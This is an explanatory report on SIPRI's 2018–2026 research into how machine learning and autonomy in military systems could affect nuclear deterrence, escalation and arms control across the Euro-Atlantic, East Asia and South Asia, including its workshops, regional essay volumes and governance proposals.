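# SIPRI's research on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk

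## What did SIPRI set out to study, and how?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, is an independent institute in Sweden that uses publicly available information to study conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. From 2018 to 2020, its researchers ran a project called "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability and nuclear risk". They studied how advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could affect relations between nuclear-armed states and the likelihood of nuclear war, and whether the effects would differ across Europe and North America, East Asia, and South Asia.

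The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work through one of eight grants it made for research on emerging threats in nuclear security. SIPRI announced that Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on emerging technologies, and Lora Saalman, then head of its China programme, would lead the project.

SIPRI had published a book on the subject, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1987. By 2018, AI had advanced rapidly since then, and governments had begun to discuss autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional arms. Boulanin (2019) pointed out in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that those talks did not cover nuclear weapons.

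### Deterrence and how it can fail

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), the project's final report, defines strategic stability narrowly, as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first or to build up their nuclear forces. The term has many other meanings, and some writers extend it to peaceful relations in general. The report defines nuclear risk as the likelihood that someone uses a nuclear weapon.

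In a simple example, two hostile countries, A and B, each keep nuclear missiles in silos on land and on a few submarines. Under nuclear deterrence, A does not attack B because the damage from B's nuclear retaliation would outweigh anything A could win. This depends on B's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A can target B's silos because their locations are fixed, so B relies mainly on its submarines, which A cannot find. When both countries can retaliate in this way, and both know it, they are in a state of mutually assured destruction, and a first strike makes no sense for either.

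Suppose A builds a fleet of underwater drones, and B fears that they can track its submarines. Strategists use the word counterforce for attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces, and for the weapons and sensors suited to such attacks. In a crisis, B might conclude that it must fire its missiles or lose them. This would weaken crisis stability, the absence of an incentive to strike first. In quieter years, B might build more missiles instead, which would weaken arms race stability, the absence of an incentive to add to one's nuclear forces. All of this could happen even if the drones didn't work, as long as B believed they did.

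B's missiles are also useless unless its leaders learn of an attack in time and can get an order to the crews. The people, procedures and systems that carry warnings and launch orders make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States and the Soviet Union saw a use for automation in NC3 as early as the 1960s. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. If Perimetr had been switched on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff's war room had been lost, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

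Technical failure or unauthorized use could cause accidental escalation and start a nuclear war between two states that neither wanted. In the best-known near miss, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, thought that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm.

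Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act. For example, state A might choose to fight a conventional war and bomb state B's radars to protect its own aircraft. If B also relies on those radars to watch for nuclear attack, it may conclude that one is coming and fire its nuclear missiles, starting a nuclear war that A did not intend. Elsewhere in the final report, Boulanin and colleagues use a somewhat wider definition, under which any intentional step counts if the opponent unexpectedly reads it as crossing a threshold.

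### Machine learning and autonomy

SIPRI's researchers used "artificial intelligence" as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that previously required human thought. They focused on two areas of AI.

In machine learning, a program finds statistical relationships in large amounts of data instead of following rules written out by engineers. A's engineers might train a system on thousands of underwater recordings, some with a submarine and some without, so that it can detect a submarine in a new recording. Engineers can see what goes into such a system and what comes out, but they struggle to work out how one led to the other. They therefore cannot easily predict what it will do with data unlike its training examples. This is a problem for A because the sea may sound different in wartime, and little data exists on wars between nuclear powers.

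Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. A's drone is autonomous if it can patrol for weeks without an operator. Machine learning has made autonomous machines more capable, but autonomy and machine learning can each exist without the other. Ballistic missiles steered themselves to their targets long before the current wave of machine learning, and a machine-learning system may only flag a suspicious radar track for an officer. Software like this, which analyses information and suggests options for a human to decide on, is called a decision-support system.

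Human control is the requirement that people, not machines, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), Fei Su and colleagues find broad agreement on the principle but differing views on how to apply it. With a decision-support system, for example, an officer who has four minutes and only the software's information about events still formally makes the decision, so people can disagree about whether this counts as human control.

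Boulanin and colleagues use "AI" to mean narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, such as translating a text or recognizing objects in an image, and works reliably only on those tasks. They don't use the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have flexible, general ability comparable to a human's.

### The workshops and the publications

The project's main hypothesis was that the effect of military AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk would vary by region. The researchers expected it to depend on the size and sophistication of arsenals, how quickly states adopt technology, geography and political tension, the technical balance between rivals, and the maturity of their relations. They also thought much of the small existing literature was too Western and too abstract.

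SIPRI held three regional workshops and a final one to compare the regions. The first, on Europe and North America, took place in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018. SIPRI counted more than 35 participants from 14 countries, including China, India, Israel and Pakistan. The second was in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018, co-hosted with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and the third was in Colombo, Sri Lanka, on 25–26 February 2019, with the Pathfinder Foundation. The final workshop, in New York on 8–9 May 2019, also looked at confidence-building measures, which are steps rival states take to reduce mistrust, such as exchanging information. It drew over 25 experts from 11 countries, according to the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*.

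The regional meetings were partly an exercise in introductions. AI specialists and nuclear strategists seldom work together, and the organizers wanted each group to learn what the other knew. In Stockholm and Beijing, participants heard panel discussions and then split into smaller groups to work through the risks and possible remedies. Many of the speakers afterwards turned their talks into essays, which express their own views and not SIPRI's. The essays fill three volumes with a common title, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, and a joint report followed:

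- Volume I, *Euro-Atlantic Perspectives* (May 2019). Boulanin edited essays by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States, including a computer scientist, a Swedish defence researcher and two United Nations disarmament officials.
- Volume II, *East Asian Perspectives* (October 2019). Saalman (2019) edited essays by 13 experts from China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.
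- Volume III, *South Asian Perspectives* (April 2020). Topychkanov (2020), a SIPRI specialist on nuclear arms control, edited essays by eight experts from India, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia and Sri Lanka.
- *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (June 2020), the final report. Boulanin was lead author, with Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson.

Boulanin therefore edited only the first of the three volumes. The editors used the same definitions throughout, though these did not fit every region equally well. The idea of strategic stability came from the Soviet–American rivalry, and Topychkanov reports that scholars still disagree over whether its cold war meaning applies to South Asia.

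### The evidence and its limits

Boulanin and colleagues organized the final report around four questions:

1. What is the state of AI, and what capabilities could nuclear-armed states draw from recent and foreseeable advances?
2. Why, and how heavily, are these states investing in AI, do they have concrete plans to use it in their nuclear forces, and do the regions differ?
3. What might military adoption of AI do to strategic stability and nuclear risk, and how does this vary by region?
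4. How should states reduce or prevent the risks, within regions and across them?

To answer the second question, the team profiled eight states, four in Asia (China, India, North Korea and Pakistan) and four in the Euro-Atlantic region (Russia, France, the United States and the United Kingdom). Each profile covers the government's aims for AI and its armed forces' adoption of it, from early warning and command to weapon delivery and non-nuclear operations such as cyberwarfare. The team left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, although SIPRI had referred to nine nuclear-armed states in its original announcement. The omission leaves a gap, since SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, mentions growing nuclear rivalries in the Middle East in his preface to the report.

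Open sources work well for countries whose governments publish a lot. In 2016 US government auditors disclosed that the armed forces still coordinated nuclear operations with 8-inch floppy disks, and by 2019 the press was reporting that solid-state storage had replaced them. The team had much less to work with for North Korea, so it turned to university journals, including a 2018 paper from Kim Il Sung University on detecting network intrusions with neural networks. It reasoned that such papers can count as evidence of military applications because the state controls all advanced research. That is a large inference, since a paper showing that somebody has studied a technique does not establish that any army unit uses it. The team found no public evidence that North Korea had applied machine learning or autonomy in the nuclear domain. However, its table of North Korean adoption uses the same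 symbol for "no" and "unclear", so readers cannot tell whether a system does not exist or outsiders have never seen it.

Perimetr is a good reason to take that difference seriously. Moscow kept the system secret until the end of the cold war, so an open-source survey in 1986 would have missed it. Even now, Boulanin and colleagues can cite reports of an upgrade but cannot say whether it involves AI. Governments may also exaggerate or play down their progress, and AI is harder to observe than a missile because it is software that can run inside almost any system. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the final report, Boulanin said that answers about when, how and by whom AI would be brought into nuclear forces "can only be speculative" and that the nuclear-armed states had not been transparent.

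The workshops mostly provide evidence about beliefs. A Chinese strategist can explain, for example, which American weapons worry people in Beijing. Such beliefs are part of the subject, not merely a stand-in for missing facts, because deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other. But we can learn little from them about what China's missile forces have installed.

The regional volumes are also a fairly loose test of their underlying hypothesis, because each had its own editor, contributors and themes. Even within volume I, Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organization, wrote about machine learning in US forces, while Topychkanov wrote mainly about autonomy in Russian ones. Boulanin suggests that this contrast could stem from different national approaches to AI in nuclear decision-making. It could also stem from the two writers'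 own interests, and the essays alone are not enough to tell which.

### Later work

SIPRI has kept up this research in two of its programmes. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme covers AI among other new technologies, for instance in its project SIPRI's *Emerging technologies and nuclear risk in South Asia*. Boulanin now directs a separate Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. The institute's SIPRI publication list for 2024 to 2026 includes four works on AI and nuclear weapons and a recent one on military AI more broadly:

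- September 2024: Vladislav Chernavskikh, *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence: Technological Promises and Practical Realities*.
- March 2025: Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.
- June 2025: Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, again with a Carnegie grant.
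- October 2025: Su and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.
- February 2026: Goussac and Boulanin, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*.

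## How could military AI lead to nuclear use, and what does SIPRI propose?

In SIPRI's 2020 final report, Boulanin and colleagues describe how AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or deliberate nuclear war. AI usually does so by changing what leaders know, how long they have to think, or how safe they believe their own weapons are. Few of the paths involve a machine launching a missile. AI used outside the nuclear forces can also have these effects, and is the subject of Chernavskikh and Palayer's June 2025 SIPRI paper on escalation.

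### Less time to decide

Armed forces adopt AI partly because software that sorts sensor data quickly should give commanders more time to think. But when rivals adopt it too, the fighting speeds up and everyone has less time. Boulanin and colleagues see a paradox, because the faster pace creates a need for still more automation in early warning and command.

The danger depends heavily on how a country keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States can launch some of their missiles within minutes on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect this to lower the risk, because a slower launch leaves more time to discover a mistake.

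In May 2025 India attacked Pakistan with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. In SIPRI's October 2025 report, Su and colleagues see this as an incentive for Pakistan to use AI to speed up its nuclear response. The missile's speed and the short distance probably explain the 30–45 seconds better than its AI guidance does, so AI's larger role may be as a tempting way to cope with decision times that are already short.

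### False alarms and machine advice

Participants in SIPRI's workshops discussed a modern version of the Petrov incident, in which an early-warning system that uses machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to respond. Some expected officers to accept the system's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias, because it would detect more than older systems. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that countries with weapons on alert check each warning against several systems. Others answered that a poorer or more insecure state might skip those checks, and that complex software would make it harder to tell a malfunction from a hack or a real attack.

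Checks are essential because real attacks are so rare. To illustrate with invented numbers (not SIPRI's), suppose that one warning event in a million is a real attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. Over a million events, it will probably catch the one attack but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. An officer who has heard that the detector catches 99% of attacks could easily believe that an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

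A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both sounded the alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 50%, and if a third did too, it would be about 99.9%. But if all three had learned from the same data and misread the same things, the extra alarms would add almost nothing. This is a good reason to use different kinds of sensors and algorithms trained on different data, a safeguard that Boulanin and colleagues recommend.

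Engineers could also make a detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks. Su and colleagues point out that militaries fear missed attacks too, especially stealthy and precise ones, and that this fear pushes them to adopt more AI.

Leaders will also get advice from decision-support systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish between systems that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend what to do. Even a system that only describes can influence a decision through its layout or choice of words. The quality of a prediction depends on its subject. Software can use the laws of physics to calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but it has much less basis for inferring what an enemy government intends.

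Because there is so little data on nuclear war, engineers would have to train a forecasting system on wargames, which contain their designers' assumptions about the enemy. Workshop participants therefore doubted that any state would start a nuclear war based on a forecast alone. They expected leaders to look for confirmation from human intelligence or wait until sensors detected a launch.

### Threats to second-strike forces

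The 2020 report examines the fear that swarms of cheap underwater drones could find and follow nuclear-armed submarines. Naval specialists are very sceptical. Seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need, and Boulanin and colleagues agree that finding a submarine in the open ocean will remain extremely difficult. Drones could more easily watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach the ocean. This would worry countries with only a few submarines, such as China, France, India and the United Kingdom.

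AI could also improve conventional missiles, stealthy drones and cyberattacks that can hit nuclear forces. The risk is greater because many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a state using AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack, which would be inadvertent escalation.

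AI advances have become military capabilities faster than Boulanin and colleagues expected in 2020, when they predicted that the latest ones would take many years, if not decades. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that large and varied arsenals will remain fairly secure in the near term, because destroying submarines, silos and air bases together would still take an enormous force, but they consider smaller arsenals more vulnerable.

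A country might also use nuclear weapons deliberately because AI had helped make its enemy far stronger in conventional war. Some workshop participants found this more credible than a preventive strike based on a forecast. But SIPRI describes AI as only one cause of the imbalance, and says the two countries would already have to be in a deep crisis or at war.

### Fear of a rival's AI

A government can react to a rival's AI before it works, and because software is so hard to observe, it may assume the worst. Boulanin and colleagues list five possible reactions:

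- It could race to adopt AI itself, and lower its safety standards to keep up.
- It could build more or better nuclear weapons.
- It could abandon a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.
- It could keep its weapons at higher readiness. Some workshop participants thought that AI alone would not be enough to cause this.
- It could automate retaliation.

The Soviet Union built its Perimetr system, the precedent for automated retaliation, because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Such automation can help calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, but it also creates a new way for a technical fault to start a war. Boulanin and colleagues think no major nuclear power is likely to automate its command system fully, though they could imagine North Korea being tempted. Workshop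 participants noted general agreement that full automation would be morally wrong, but no treaty forbids it.

### Hacking and deception

AI systems give attackers new targets. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns. In input manipulation, an attacker feeds misleading data to a system already in use, which might cause it to misidentify an aircraft, for instance. Either technique could produce a false warning or hide a real attack. Defences often have a drawback, because hardening a system against these attacks may make it worse at recognizing new threats.

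An attacker could also deceive people directly. Boulanin and colleagues discuss a faked video that appears to show chemical weapons killing American soldiers in Syria. Because chemical weapons count as weapons of mass destruction, the public might debate nuclear retaliation. A second fake could suggest that the United States had put its nuclear forces on high alert, which might lead other countries to do the same. The researchers expected intelligence agencies to expose such fakes eventually, but some participants, particularly from India and Pakistan, worried that states were unequally prepared and that a crisis could start if just one of them believed a fake.

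In 2020 the authors were also somewhat reassured that making a convincing fake took skill and data. That barrier is much lower now, and Su and colleagues report that AI-generated deepfakes spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

### A crisis near Murmansk

One workshop participant devised a crisis that begins with a lost drone. In order of events, it runs as follows:

1. A non-nuclear ally of the United States loses control of an underwater surveillance drone that was supposed to stay just outside Russian waters. The ally does not tell Washington.
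2. Russian underwater sensors near Murmansk, a major naval base, detect an unknown object. It could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.
3. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert.
4. American sensors detect the change, and the United States puts its own forces on high alert.

AI matters most at the start of the crisis, because autonomy lets the ally send a drone where it might not risk a crew, and the loss of that drone triggers the events that follow. Machine learning might also help each side interpret its sensor data, but the crisis could unfold the same way without it. People make the other important choices. The ally's officials send the drone close to a nuclear base and then keep quiet about losing it, Russian commanders raise their alert level without knowing what they have found, and American commanders raise theirs in response. A call from the ally to Washington,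 and from Washington to Moscow, could end the crisis at any of these points.

The scenario ends with both countries on alert, but without nuclear use. For it to escalate further, one country would have to, for example, attack a vessel it blamed for the intrusion, and the other would have to read the attack as the start of a strike on its nuclear submarines. Boulanin and colleagues call the scenario a remote possibility. They also describe a real incident from December 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later without serious damage to relations. They argue that seizing a crewed submarine would have gone very differently.

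### Benefits and practical limits

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Better early warning could give leaders more time and clearer information about events, and software that predicts equipment failures could prevent some accidents. Analysts could use machine learning to search satellite images for signs of secret nuclear activity, or to improve the seismic monitoring that detects nuclear tests. Good training data for this work is hard to assemble, though, and a government accused of cheating could dismiss the findings of an opaque system.

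Boulanin and colleagues expect AI's overall effect on stability to depend on the balance between rivals. AI could be destabilizing where it widens a gap in strength, but stabilizing where two sides are evenly matched. They find it "hard to imagine how AI technology alone could be the determining trigger" of nuclear use, a view they tied to the geopolitical situation of 2020. They give political tension and poor communication at least as much weight as AI. Their claim is fairly modest, since AI could make a war much more likely without causing one by itself.

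Practical obstacles may slow the adoption of advanced AI models in nuclear forces. In a background paper for SIPRI (2024), Chernavskikh noted that these models could produce false but confident-sounding statements, and that their growing size made them even harder to interpret. Engineers also lack data on nuclear crises and would have to modify old military systems extensively to fit the models in. Some countries lack the necessary hardware and industry. Some experts therefore expected nuclear forces to stay with rule-based software, which is more predictable and already used in missile-warning systems.

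AI models have become much more capable since September 2024, so the argument from unreliable output is weaker than it was, but data on nuclear crises are still scarce. Militaries can adopt AI quickly outside their nuclear forces. Chernavskikh gives the example of an American system for detecting underwater threats, which developers built in a year by adding commercial machine learning to existing drones. The dangers from AI in conventional weapons may therefore arrive well before AI has much of a role in nuclear command.

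### From four measures to specific limits

The 2020 report ends by proposing four measures. Boulanin and colleagues want governments and experts to develop a realistic, shared understanding of the risks, and states to be more open about their military AI, including how it fits into their nuclear plans. They also propose joint work on common problems, such as how to test AI systems, and ask nuclear-armed states to discuss concrete limits.

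A ban on fully automated nuclear command and control is the clearest of these limits, and all the workshop participants were uncomfortable with such automation. But inspectors would have to read the code to check compliance, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. The authors suggest that states might have to accept a ban without verification, as they did with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The authors would also like every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States to take their missiles off high alert. They concede that neither is likely soon, and some Russian and American participants disagreed with them about no-first-use promises.

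By 2025, discussions between governments had centred on keeping a "human in the loop". In SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan argue that this focus is too narrow, because it mainly concerns the final decision to use a weapon. It is also politically convenient, since it does not require states to change their forces or strategies fundamentally. The paper proposes two tiers of rules. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions, then agree on red lines for particular systems and update these as the technology changed. Common testing standards, simulated attacks on AI software and hotlines for AI incidents would support the rules. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan consider the access needed to verify AI in nuclear systems practically impossible, so their plan relies heavily on building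 trust.

The October report by Su and colleagues discusses what the human must be able to do. A person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, but governments do not use the terms consistently. Su and colleagues look for better criteria in United Nations talks on autonomous conventional weapons. In those talks, states said that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to use their own judgement, restrict the weapon's tasks and targets, change its mission and switch it off. For nuclear weapons, the report recommends that states specify how human oversight should work at each stage, from warning and targeting to advice and authorization.

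They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. Another proposal is for rules of conduct modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea, which could help in a crisis like the one near Murmansk. Some officials from non-nuclear states object to the language of human control because they worry it could make a nuclear attack seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it.

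### When does a human decision-maker help?

Petrov doubted his computer because of his own understanding of nuclear war, which gave him evidence the computer didn't have. Perimetr also left the launch to a person, but the officer in the bunker might have had little information beyond what the system had already registered. Both arrangements count as having a human in the loop, but only Petrov was in a good position to catch a mistake.

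Decision-support systems could put more officers in a position like that of the man in the bunker. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that these systems raise the risk mainly by undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement, and less by removing people altogether. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that forecasting software has convinced leaders that an attack is a thousand times more likely than usual. They would then think a single alarm had about a 50% chance of being real, instead of 0.1%. Any analysts they asked for a second opinion might have based their views on the same software.

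Petrov's case is also a biased sample, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, we would not be studying it as a near miss. Conventional forces have a less reassuring record. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had an automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as an example of operators trusting a system too little and acting on wrong assumptions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces in two incidents because, in their view, operators could not regain a grasp of the situation in time. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision is not much use without good training, clear displays and thorough testing.

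A person with poor information can still prevent a disaster if the rules allow them to wait when in doubt. Leaders can only risk waiting if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. Secure forces and lower alert levels may therefore strengthen human control more than a rule that an officer must approve a launch within four minutes. Chernavskikh and Palayer also suggest requiring several people to authorize nuclear use at critical points. This would help most if those people did not all depend on the same software.

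## How do the dangers differ between the Euro-Atlantic, East Asia and South Asia?

SIPRI's three regional volumes cover much the same technologies but emphasize different dangers. The main concern in Europe and North America is that armed forces will trust immature systems. In East Asia, it is that American AI will expose smaller nuclear forces to attack. In South Asia, AI adds to the existing dangers of short distances, disputed borders and frequent crises. Much of the variation depends on which side is stronger in each rivalry.

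### Stronger and weaker rivals

In the 2020 final report, Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI can help a stronger state undermine a weaker state's deterrent, but can also help the weaker state restore mutual vulnerability, in which each side can retaliate against the other. Saalman's 2019 volume on East Asia had already described both possibilities. Experts in the region hoped that AI would be an equalizer but also feared that it would entrench the dominance of stronger states.

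An example with invented numbers shows why the size of an arsenal matters. Suppose a weaker state has 20 mobile missile launchers, and its rival has an 80% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, four launchers survive on average, and the chance of losing all 20 is about 1%. If AI raises the rival's success rate to 95%, one launcher survives on average, and the chance of losing them all rises to about 36%. At that same rate, a state with 200 launchers would have ten left on average, and its chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 29,000.

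The weaker state could also use AI, for example to plan less predictable routes or design better decoys, and might bring the success rate back down to 80%. But the launchers' chances of survival may not be independent. If the rival has used software to work out the rules that govern where launchers go, it may find nearly all of them at once, which would make a total loss much more likely than these figures imply.

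Neither government can observe the true success rate, so each has to act on an estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, proposes a theory of how technological progress and beliefs about it together affect the risks states will take with AI in the nuclear domain.

### Europe and North America

Boulanin's Euro-Atlantic volume focuses mainly on the rivalry between Russia and the United States. Its contributors broadly agree that armed forces may underestimate how easily current AI fails in unfamiliar conditions or is deceived by an enemy.

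Essays by Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, and Jean-Marc Rickli, a Swiss security scholar, differ in emphasis. Horowitz considers nuclear command, delivery systems and AI in conventional forces, and other SIPRI authors cite him on automation bias. They cite Rickli on how AI could expose missile submarines and tempt a state to fire its weapons before losing them. A state can reduce automation bias by training its own officers and testing its own systems, but the danger from exposed submarines depends on what its opponent builds, so it is harder to address without an agreement.

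Russia and the United States have nuclear arsenals of similar size, so the imbalance between them is mainly in other weapons. Russia fears that fast, precise American conventional missiles could destroy much of its nuclear force and that missile defences could stop the rest. Better AI in either the missiles or the defences would add to this fear.

One Russian response is Poseidon, an autonomous, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle. Vasily Kashin, a Russian analyst in Saalman's volume, links it to Russia's second-strike capability. Here autonomy would help the side that feels weaker, because ballistic missile defences cannot stop an underwater vehicle. Dmitry Stefanovich, another Russian researcher, suggests in Topychkanov's South Asian volume that Poseidon might instead gather information or lay mines. An American commander who detected one might not know its task.

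Stefanovich also thinks fully automated launch through Perimetr is technically feasible, although people are still involved. He thinks Russia might again delegate launch authority to the system in advance if relations worsened quickly, for instance because the United States had deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

China complicates any agreement between the United States and Russia. The United States could also use sensors that find Chinese mobile missiles to look for Russian ones, so it may be reluctant to accept limits that apply only to itself and Russia.

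In his summary of the Euro-Atlantic essays, Boulanin highlights the danger that a state will overreact to a rival's AI, for instance by adopting untested technology. Several contributors thought that AI mostly worsens existing risks, so established remedies such as lowering alert levels and exchanging information are still useful.

### East Asia

Saalman's volume has 13 authors, including five from China, three from South Korea, two each from Japan and Russia, and Saalman, who is American. Among them are a Japanese lieutenant colonel, a disarmament diplomat and two nuclear engineers. The essays focus mainly on relations among China, Russia and the United States, and many authors worry about the use of AI for reconnaissance.

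Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, describes how AI could threaten China's land-based missiles. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on mobile missiles that are hard to find, so an American president cannot be sure of destroying them all. Li calls this "first-strike uncertainty". If AI let the United States learn the missiles' routes and launch sites, this uncertainty would disappear. China would then have to keep its weapons at higher alert, and both countries would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

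Li cites a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri, where researchers trained a model on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. The model found Chinese sites in 42 minutes with about 90% accuracy, while a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. But it performed poorly against camouflage. Launchers that move and hide are also harder targets than air-defence sites, and an attacker has to hit them before they drive away.

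Li wants China and the United States to exchange information about their plans for AI and to acknowledge that each is vulnerable to the other. He also recommends that the weaker side use AI for concealment, deception and quieter submarines. Better sensors might also keep a navy from mistaking a nuclear-armed submarine for a conventional one and sinking it.

Arie Koichi, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, looks at a larger set of rivalries. AI could help missile defences stop North Korean missiles, but China and Russia might fear for their own retaliatory forces and respond by building them up. North Korea has few missiles and might use them in a crisis for fear of losing them. Japan and South Korea depend on an American promise of nuclear protection, so Arie wants the nuclear powers to consult them. If the United States openly accepted its vulnerability to China, as Li proposes,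 its allies might doubt that it would risk nuclear war for them.

Saalman concludes that states that feel outmatched may accept the risks of autonomy to avoid being caught off guard. She stresses their fear of a "false negative", in which a warning system misses a real attack, the opposite of the false alarm in the Petrov incident. A government with this fear may tolerate more false alarms. One Chinese workshop participant feared that successive attacks might turn China's second strike into a "third strike" and leave China with no chance to retaliate. The participant said that China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

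Some other Chinese experts are more optimistic. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information, and that a country could offset a rival's AI by strengthening its missile silos. She also reports that a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building, while keeping its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This fits Li's prediction, but China would have reason to build these capabilities even without American advances in AI.

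In a 2020 talk published by the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, Saalman proposed that unofficial and semi-official dialogues cover AI in both conventional and nuclear forces. She thought these dialogues could prepare the way for talks among China, Russia and the United States if each country's concerns were raised.

### South Asia

The rivalry between India and Pakistan gets the most attention in Topychkanov's volume. The contributors worry mainly about surveillance, early warning, precise conventional weapons and drones near disputed borders. Topychkanov treats China, India and Pakistan as a nuclear triangle, but none of the eight contributors is Chinese. Two are Indian, two Sri Lankan, two Russian, one Pakistani and one Dutch.

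Kritika Roy, an Indian research analyst, expected her country to adopt AI slowly because its military procurement is risk-averse. She thought that putting machine learning into critical systems would take many years and "probably need another revolution in AI". She thought AI could give leaders better information but could also lead to an arms race, and she did not think technology alone was responsible for the region's instability.

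Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani researcher, was more worried. She argued that India was moving towards pre-emptive attacks on Pakistan's nuclear forces, citing its air and missile defences, its March 2019 anti-satellite weapon test and longer-range cruise missiles such as BrahMos. She thought AI would make this combination more dangerous by improving surveillance and targeting.

Most of Sial's evidence is about technologies other than AI, so it supports a claim about Indian strategy better than one about AI. Some of it is also weak. She treats India's launch of 104 satellites on one rocket as evidence that India could put several warheads on one missile, but releasing satellites is easier than aiming warheads at separate targets.

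Later events partly support both Sial and Roy. India used BrahMos missiles with AI-based guidance against Pakistan in May 2025, as Sial might have expected. But Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, finds that AI is entering the two countries' conventional forces and is not yet running nuclear launch systems, which is consistent with Roy's forecast. Concerns about retaliatory forces also remain. Sethi (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, warns that a crisis can become unstable if one side can do harm without fearing retaliation, and that military AI has raised concerns about this.

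India is stronger than Pakistan but weaker than China, so the same Indian system could help offset China's advantage and also threaten Pakistan. Pakistan could respond by hiding more missiles or sending some to sea. Sial points out that Pakistan guards against accidents by storing warheads apart from their delivery systems, which is impractical for weapons deployed at sea. Pakistan might therefore protect its ability to retaliate but increase the risk of accidental or unauthorized use.

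The three-way relationship between India, Pakistan and China also makes arms control harder. According to Topychkanov, Pakistan wants a nuclear arms control agreement with India, but India cares more about limiting China's arsenal, and China shows no interest in exchanging nuclear data with India. SIPRI's *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021) recommends flexible groupings of these three countries with Russia and the United States.

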